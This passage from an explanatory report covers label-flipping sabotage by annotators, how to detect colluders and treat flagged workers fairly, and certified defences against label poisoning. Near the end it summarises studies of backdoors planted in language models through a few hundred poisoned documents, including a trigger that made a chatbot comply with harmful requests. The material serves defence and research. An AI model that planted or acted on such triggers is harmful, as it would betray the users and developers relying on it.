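Li and colleagues compared removing flagged examples with removing random ones, without matching the classes, on 22 sets of noisy labels. Removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy every time, by 11.6 points on average, while random removal changed it by less than two points in either direction. The largest gains, 28 to 47 points, came from data with 60% of the labels flipped. On clean data the audit removed at most 1.2% of the examples, and accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points.

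Other cleaning methods have made models worse. *SELECT* (2025) compared ways of removing mislabelled images from training data for models that read text in photographs. Its own method raised accuracy, but most of the alternatives lowered it.

Dropping flagged apps from the training data didn't help Dobles Montalvan and colleagues either. None of their three methods, alone or together, improved the model that predicts removals from Google Play, and performance fell further as more apps were dropped. Yet many of the flagged labels probably were wrong for the model's purpose. The model was meant to predict removals for breaking the store's rules, but a "removed" label could also mean that the developer had withdrawn the app voluntarily. Among removed apps that two malware scanners had independently confirmed as malicious, flagged apps appeared at only 0.43 times the expected rate under the strictest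 standard.

One possible explanation is that the test labels had the same problem. If 10% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%. At a true accuracy of 97%, it scores 87.6%, so a gain of two points looks like 1.6. Consistent errors distort the result more, because a model that has learned the same errors is scored as correct when it repeats them. The test set therefore needs hand-checked labels, even if that makes it much smaller.

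The team should also compare accuracy by class, because overall accuracy can hide damage to a rare class, as it did in the attack on trucks. If the team suspects an attack, it should test the behaviour the attacker may have wanted to change, since better detection doesn't always produce a safer model.

### Moving from labels to a suspected annotator

Base rates matter even more when the flag is on a person. Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators are saboteurs. A check that catches 90% of them and falsely flags 2% of the others will flag nine saboteurs and about 20 honest people.

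Retesting the flagged annotators on new items removes most of these false alarms. The gold test described earlier, with 108 items and a threshold of 12 errors, would flag up to 10 of 1,000 normal annotators by chance. A second test with 108 new items would probably clear all of them, since each has at most a 1% chance of failing again. Reusing the original items would not help, because they contain the same unlucky errors.

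Even a confirmed high error rate doesn't show intent. The following evidence helps distinguish mistakes from sabotage, though none of it is conclusive.

| Evidence | Suggests an honest mistake | Suggests intent |
|---|---|---|
| Other annotators with the same instructions | Make the same errors | Don't make them |
| Easy and difficult items | Errors are mostly on difficult items | Errors are just as common on easy ones |
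| Gold items that annotators can recognise | About as many errors as elsewhere | Far fewer errors than elsewhere |
| After an explanation of the error | The errors stop | They continue, or move to another class |
| Related accounts | No connection | Several accounts make the same unusual errors on the same items |

Someone who shares an account or uses a chatbot can produce several of the patterns in the last column without wanting to damage the model. Poor working conditions can also cause errors. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, 87% of whom said they were regularly given tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Among those with an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. The survey comes from a union campaign and may not be representative. On one project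 described by bianet, team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and annotators worried that one badly rated task would get them removed. A team should rule out these causes before accusing anyone.

Quarantining labels requires less evidence than suspending a person, because the team keeps the suspect labels out of training without deleting them and can restore them if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It makes sense to quarantine labels as soon as a fresh sample confirms an unusual error rate, or earlier if training is about to start and the labels concern safety. To decide how far back to quarantine, reviewers can check a sample of the person's labels from each month, mixed with other people's work. If the errors began in June, the labels from May can stay in training. The sample sizes given for gold items apply to these checks too, and if the team suspects a targeted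 attack, the samples should again come from the affected class.

### What a fair process needs

A false flag can cost someone their income. *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020) describes an experiment in which the researchers rejected the work of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had misunderstood one part of the task. The workers probably misunderstood it because the researchers had called it "practice" instead of "validation". Those who complained could finish that part and have the rejection reversed. One of them wrote that the platform was their only source of income and that a rejection would reduce their chances of better-paid work. Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021), in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*, note that some clients reject work in bulk when the results disappoint them, which lowers the approval scores of good and bad workers alike. Incomplete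 instructions sometimes cause those disappointing results.

There is little public evidence on how often annotation platforms wrongly remove people or reverse a decision on appeal. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) found that clients had rejected 6,306 of about 1.03 million reviewed tasks, or 0.6%. But workers may abandon tasks to avoid a rejection, and the figure doesn't show how many rejections were justified. *Boomerang* (2019) says that clients on Mechanical Turk could refuse payment and workers couldn't contest it.

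The evidence from newer platforms consists mostly of individual complaints. One Outlier worker told AlgorithmWatch (*The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*) that the company suspended their account for an alleged policy breach, didn't pay them for $20–30 of work, and gave no proper response to their questions. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions. A petition, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, claims that hundreds of people lost accounts and earned pay without explanation or appeal. These are allegations, and some suspensions were probably justified, since Outlier accounts are traded. Outsiders can't tell how many without published reasons or appeal results. Outsourcing also makes appeals harder. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes data workers trying to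 get answers across borders from firms that may not have a physical office.

The European Union's new Platform Work Directive would require a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system made or supported that decision, or a decision to refuse payment, the platform would have to give written reasons by the day it takes effect. The worker could ask for a review, and the platform would have to reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform would have to correct it or pay compensation. The directive also limits investigations, for example by banning automated systems from processing workers' private conversations.

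Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) lists translation among the kinds of work the directive covers, so the directive probably covers labelling through a platform too. But the directive depends on national laws, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). The International Labour Organization's Convention 193, a global treaty adopted in June 2026, explicitly covers data labelling. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) says the treaty gives workers the right to request a written explanation and a review involving a human when they lose pay or access to their account because of an automated decision. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and the United States voted against it.

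Telling annotators why they were flagged can help them hide cheating. For this reason, under the internal guidance on OpenAI projects that Cox obtained, reviewers should not say why they suspect someone of using AI. But an honest annotator can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. A reasonable compromise is to show the person a set of disputed labels and the rule each one seems to break, without revealing the detection thresholds or the other gold items. Any gold items in that set then need replacing, which is a small burden compared with wrongly removing someone.

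The annotator should have a chance to respond before losing access, unless waiting would put other data at risk. In that case, the team can pause new assignments while it investigates and still pay for work already done. Different people should raise the suspicion, decide the case, and hear any appeal. Recording the outcome of every appeal gives the team evidence about its false alarms, although it misses people who were wrongly flagged but didn't appeal.

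## What a patient attacker can still get through

A patient attacker corrupts labels slowly, selectively or through several accounts, so that no single pattern stands out. The checks described so far work best against people who make many errors, and a few flipped labels can always be mistaken for honest errors. A team can still make flipped labels harder to disguise, and it can train its model so that a limited number of them do little harm.

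### Fifty flips among 10,000 labels

Suppose an annotator labels 10,000 items and normally gets 5% of them wrong, or about 500 errors, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 21.8. If the annotator also flips 50 labels that would otherwise have been right, the total rises to about 550, which is 2.3 standard deviations above normal. Even if someone checked all 10,000 labels, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag this annotator only about half the time.

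A team that checked every label would find and correct the flips anyway. If it checks a random 5%, it should find 25 ordinary errors, with a standard deviation of 4.9, and only two or three of the flips. Those flips raise the expected error count by half a standard deviation, so the same test would flag the annotator about 3.5% of the time.

For *F* flips among *N* labels, a normal error rate *p* and a checked share *c*, the excess in standard deviations is

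*F* × √*c* / √(*Np*(1 − *p*))

Because of the square root, checking four times as many labels only doubles the excess.

Even checking every label may not be enough, because a team rarely knows an annotator's normal error rate exactly. If honest annotators' error rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, their error counts on 10,000 labels have a standard deviation of about 100. Fifty extra errors are only half a standard deviation, and more checking won't help because the variation comes from differences between people. Comparing annotators with their own earlier work avoids this problem if that work was honest, but a change this small takes a long time to detect.

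### Testing smaller groups

Suppose all 50 flips fall among 200 items of one class, on which this annotator normally has a 2% error rate. The flips are much easier to see if the team checks that class separately.

| Labels checked | Ordinary errors | Errors added by the flips | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 2.3 |
| A random 500 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| All 200 in the affected class | 4 | 50 | 25 |
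| Ten of those 200 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

But the team doesn't know which class to check. Suppose it has 50 annotators and divides each one's work into 50 groups of 200 items. Assume the usual error rate is 2% in every group. Checking ten items in each of the 2,500 groups takes 25,000 checks, or 5% of all the labels. If the team flags every group with at least two errors, it has an 80% chance of catching the affected group, but it will also flag about 40 unaffected ones. With the Bonferroni correction, a flag requires five errors out of ten, and the chance of catching the affected group falls to 10%.

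It is better to keep the loose threshold and check the rest of each flagged group. That adds about 7,600 checks across the 40 false alarms. Among the remaining 190 items, an unaffected group should have about four errors and the affected group about 51, so the second check will distinguish them in nearly every case. The team can also check more items in the groups where flips would do the most harm. If it checks 40 items per group, the Bonferroni threshold is seven errors, and the chance of catching the affected group is about 94%.

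Smaller groups help only if they match the pattern of the flips. If the team groups items by class and the 50 flips concern one topic and are spread evenly across 50 classes, each class gains only one error. Neighbour checks may miss such flips too, because they catch fewer errors when a wrong label matches the labels of similar items. A team can't test every possible grouping, but it can start with the errors it most fears, such as replies about weapons labelled "safe", and have experts check those items regardless of who labelled them.

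### How colluders come to look reliable

Teams collect several labels per item partly so that honest annotators can outvote a dishonest one. That fails when dishonest annotators coordinate their answers, or when one person controls several bought accounts, because majority voting and the Dawid-Skene model both assume that annotators make errors independently.

Suppose five annotators label the same 1,000 items, split evenly between two classes. Three are honest, and each gets a random 20% wrong. The other two collude, giving the same wrong answer on 200 items and the right answer on the other 800. All five are 80% accurate. An honest annotator agrees with each of the others on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. The colluders agree with each other on every item, which raises their average agreement to 76%, the highest in the group.

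The Dawid-Skene loop makes this worse. The table shows its estimates when it starts from the votes and uses one accuracy per annotator.

| Round | Estimated accuracy of the colluders | Estimated accuracy of the honest annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The model treats the colluders' answers as correct, so all 200 of their wrong answers become final labels. Majority voting would leave about 104 errors, or 58 if all five annotators had made their mistakes independently.

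In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) found the same weakness with real labels. They added simulated annotators to four datasets until half the labels were simulated. When these annotators answered at random, independently of one another, the Dawid-Skene model and GLAD, a similar model that also estimates each item's difficulty, lost little accuracy. But when they all gave the same random answer to each item, accuracy fell sharply on all four datasets, with both models and with majority voting.

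### Finding colluders by their agreement

In the example, the model estimates that the honest annotators are 68% accurate. If that were true and they made errors independently, two of them would agree on 0.68² + 0.32² = 56% of items, but they agree on 68%. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses mismatches of this kind to find colluders.

In a balanced two-class task, let *a* = 2*p* − 1 for an annotator with accuracy *p*. Two independent annotators then agree with probability (1 + *a*₁*a*₂)/2. One number per annotator is enough to predict the agreement of every honest pair, and colluding pairs depart from the prediction. With *K* classes and full confusion matrices, each annotator needs *K*² numbers. The method has five steps:

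1. Calculate how often each pair of annotators agrees.
2. Find the closest table of agreement rates that fits this simple structure, allowing a few entries to be exceptions.
3. Split the annotators into two groups, so that each annotator's agreement rates resemble combinations of those of others in the same group.
4. Decide which group is honest.
5. Combine the suspected colluders' answers into one answer per item, and count it as a single annotator's when estimating the final labels.

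The agreement rates include no true labels, so they aren't enough to complete the fourth step. Traganitis and Giannakis therefore also require either that most annotators are honest, in which case the larger group is the honest one, or that the team knows at least one annotator it can trust, such as an in-house expert who labels some of the same items. With a trusted annotator, the method can work even if most of the others are colluding.

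It also requires more than *K*² honest annotators. Five are enough for two classes, but ten classes require at least 101.

Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on 60 simulated annotators and 5,000 items in three classes. The colluders gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the correct answer on the rest. As their number grew, the accuracy of the ordinary Dawid-Skene labels quickly fell to about 50%. The new method was the most accurate when fewer than half of the annotators colluded, and the version with a trusted annotator usually stayed ahead beyond that. The new method also did best in most tests that added simulated colluders to six real datasets, although its accuracy dipped on some of them when only 10% of the annotators colluded.

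The method can miss colluders who are wrong on far fewer than half of the items. When 30% of the annotators colluded on a small share of items and otherwise behaved like honest annotators, it put everyone in one group and found no colluders.

To catch rarer collusion, a team can look for pairs of annotators who make the same mistakes. If 50 annotators give 10,000 items three labels each, any two of them will share about 24 items on average. If each gets 5% wrong independently, both will be wrong on the same item only about 0.06 times on average. Fewer than one pair in 20,000 would share three or more errors by chance, so it is unlikely that any of the 1,225 pairs would. But honest annotators often make the same mistake on a confusing item, so the team should count only errors on clear items, and reviewers have to establish the right answers first.

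Assigning items at random limits the damage from colluding accounts even when nobody notices them. With 50 accounts and three labels per item, two colluding accounts hold a majority on only about 24 of 10,000 items. Ten would hold a majority on about 980, which is a strong reason to stop one person from controlling many accounts.

### Why a small share is no reassurance

For text at least, the share of flipped labels can be a poor guide to the danger they pose, so a few undetected flips may matter even if they are a tiny part of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this.

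Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase, which is a type of backdoor. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

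These experiments concerned pretraining text, not labels. An attacker who writes whole documents controls far more of what the model learns than someone who can only choose between existing answers. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an already trained chatbot on questions and answers, some of which taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. There too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. This setup is closer to annotation, but the attacker still wrote the answers. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, so the damage isn't necessarily permanent.

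Flipping 250 labels may not have the same effect, but a percentage limit on errors does little to rule out a small, targeted attack. If 250 of a million labels are flipped, a random check of 1,000 labels has a 78% chance of missing all of them. A check that finds no errors shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3,000 of the million labels are wrong.

Inspecting each training example may not be enough either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

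### Limiting each annotator's influence

The simplest defence that doesn't depend on detection is a cap on how many labels one account can supply. If a dataset has 100,000 labels and nobody may supply more than 1,000, a single dishonest account can corrupt at most 1% of them. Limiting targeted flipping also requires a cap within each class, since one account's 1,000 labels could include every truck in the dataset. With caps, the team has to recruit and train more annotators, and it loses work from its most productive ones. Caps also depend on good identity checks, because one person could open several accounts.

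When several people label each item, the team can instead reduce the weight of prolific annotators. Ueda and colleagues divide each vote by the estimated probability that the annotator would label that item. Someone who labels half of the items gets a weight of 2 per vote, and someone who labels a twentieth of them gets a weight of 20, so both have about the same total influence.

In the tests with simulated colluders, this weighting consistently improved majority voting, Dawid-Skene and GLAD. But those colluders answered every item, so the weighting affected them more than other annotators. It would do little against the same number of labels spread across many accounts that each label only a few items. On real data without added colluders, it helped where prolific annotators were less accurate than others. On one such dataset, with two labels per item, it raised the accuracy of majority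 voting from 76.9% to 80.9%. Where prolific annotators were as accurate as the rest, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

### Training on separate partitions and voting

A team can go further and train many models on separate parts of the data, then let them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed that this gives a certificate for each prediction, meaning a proof that no set of label flips up to a certain size could have changed it. The method works as follows:

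1. Sort the training examples by their inputs and deal them out into *k* partitions, like cards. Labels play no part in this, so nobody can move an example to another partition by flipping its label.
2. Train one model on the labels in each partition.
3. For a new input, choose the class that gets the most votes.

Each label belongs to one partition, so a flip can change at most one vote. Changing one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, and ties go to the runner-up, the prediction is safe against

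*r* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 1) / 2

flips, rounded down. Suppose 700 of 1,000 models vote "car" and 250 vote "truck". Then *r* is 224, because even if 224 flips each turned a "car" vote into a "truck" vote, "car" would still win by 476 to 474. The proof needs no information about where the flips are.

With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, each model is trained on only 50 labels, so Levine and Feizi first train a shared network on all 50,000 images without labels, whose features each model then uses. The certified number in the table is a median, so for at least half of the test images, the vote is right and provably stays right under that many flips.

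| Partitions | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median flips certified | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 0.8 hours |
| 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 1.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |

Increasing the number of partitions from 50 to 1,000 lowers accuracy by about two points and takes seven times as much training time, not counting the shared network. The team also has to run every model for each prediction. The certificate can never exceed half the number of partitions, and 392 flips are only 0.8% of the labels.

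The certificate compares the prediction with the one the unattacked labels would have produced, but those labels contain errors too. If annotators have mislabelled most pickups, the vote may confidently label a pickup as a truck, with a certificate that no attacker caused the error. Rare classes are also a weak point. If a class has 100 examples and there are 1,000 partitions, at least 900 models never see it, so it can hardly win a vote. A team worried about flips in a rare class can't rely on a large number of partitions.

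Voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

The same argument works if the team puts all of an annotator's labels in one partition. A dishonest annotator can then change only one vote, however many labels they flip. With 50 annotators, 50 partitions and a vote of 40 to 10, no group of 14 annotators could have changed the result. But each model would also learn its annotator's labeling habits, even if the annotator is honest, and this could lower its accuracy. A person with several accounts could also change several votes.

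### Certificates from random and exact calculations

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, had published a different certificate a few months earlier. Imagine training a classifier many times, each time flipping every label at random with probability *q*, and letting the results vote. If a large enough share *p* of them agree, a few more flips can't change the winner. For two classes, the prediction is safe against *r* flips if

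*r* ≤ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)))

With *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.999999, the right-hand side is 3.5, so the certificate covers three flips. Certifying more requires a share even closer to 1, which is impractical to measure because it would take training millions of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using a linear classifier on fixed features, which lets them calculate a lower bound on *p* directly. This takes little more time than ordinary training, but it rules out training a full neural network on the labels.

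In a test with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could change more than 99% of an unprotected classifier's test predictions, each with at most 23 label flips. The protected classifier was correct and provably safe against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, the method certified half of the test images against 175 flips, while partition voting certified half against more than twice as many.

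Both methods give cautious limits, so a prediction may survive more flips than they certify. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) were the first to calculate the true limit for neural networks, in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. An extremely wide network behaves like a support vector machine, which is simple enough that they could solve for the worst possible set of flips. The calculation time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so their experiments used only 10 or 20 labelled examples per class.

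The same paper also calculates how many predictions are safe at the same time. Most certificates let the attacker choose different flips for each test item, but a real attacker has to choose one set for the whole model. On one dataset, with a fifth of the labels flipped, no prediction was safe when the flips could differ for each item. When the attacker had to use a single set of flips, more than 40% of the predictions were safe on every network tested.

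*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes exact certificates fast enough for all of CIFAR-10 and combines them with partition voting. The original voting certificate assumes that one flip is enough to change a model's vote, so if ten models split 8 to 2, it guarantees the prediction against only two flips. But if each model needs 40 flips to change its vote, an attacker would need 120 flips to change three votes, so the prediction is safe against 119.

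This allows far fewer partitions. In one CIFAR-10 test, ten partitions certified a median of 219 flips, while 1,000 partitions with the same type of model certified 173. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that heavy partitioning is unnecessary. However, Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models had reached 392 on the same dataset, and by a stricter measure, because their median includes images that the vote gets wrong. The new method's main advantage is that it needs fewer models. A single model without partitions kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, while Levine and Feizi's method could certify nothing beyond 500.

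The exact certificates are guaranteed only for infinitely wide networks. Real networks get closer to that limit as they get wider, but for an ordinary network the certified number is only an approximation.

### Guarantees for language models

All of these certificates cover fairly small classifiers, and training hundreds of chatbots to vote on each answer would be far too expensive. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) describe strong guarantees for language models as still elusive in *Tuning without Peeking*, and propose a limited one for preference votes. Their method makes small changes to a finished model and holds a majority vote between the old and new versions. It records only which version wins, so a single vote matters only when the result is very close.

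If each comparison uses *s* votes, of which an attacker controls *m*, they put the probability that the attacker changes the outcome of *b* comparisons at no more than

*b* × (2*m* + 1) / √(2π*s*)

With 10,000 votes and ten corrupted ones, the formula limits the attacker's chance of changing the result to 8.4% for one comparison. The limit passes 100% after 12 comparisons and then guarantees nothing. With 100 million votes per comparison, it would be 8.4% after 100 comparisons, so the guarantee is useful only for services with a huge number of users. The formula also seems to underestimate the risk. If 10,000 honest votes split about evenly and the attacker can vote against whichever version is ahead, ten votes change the result about 16% of the time, which is twice the formula's limit.
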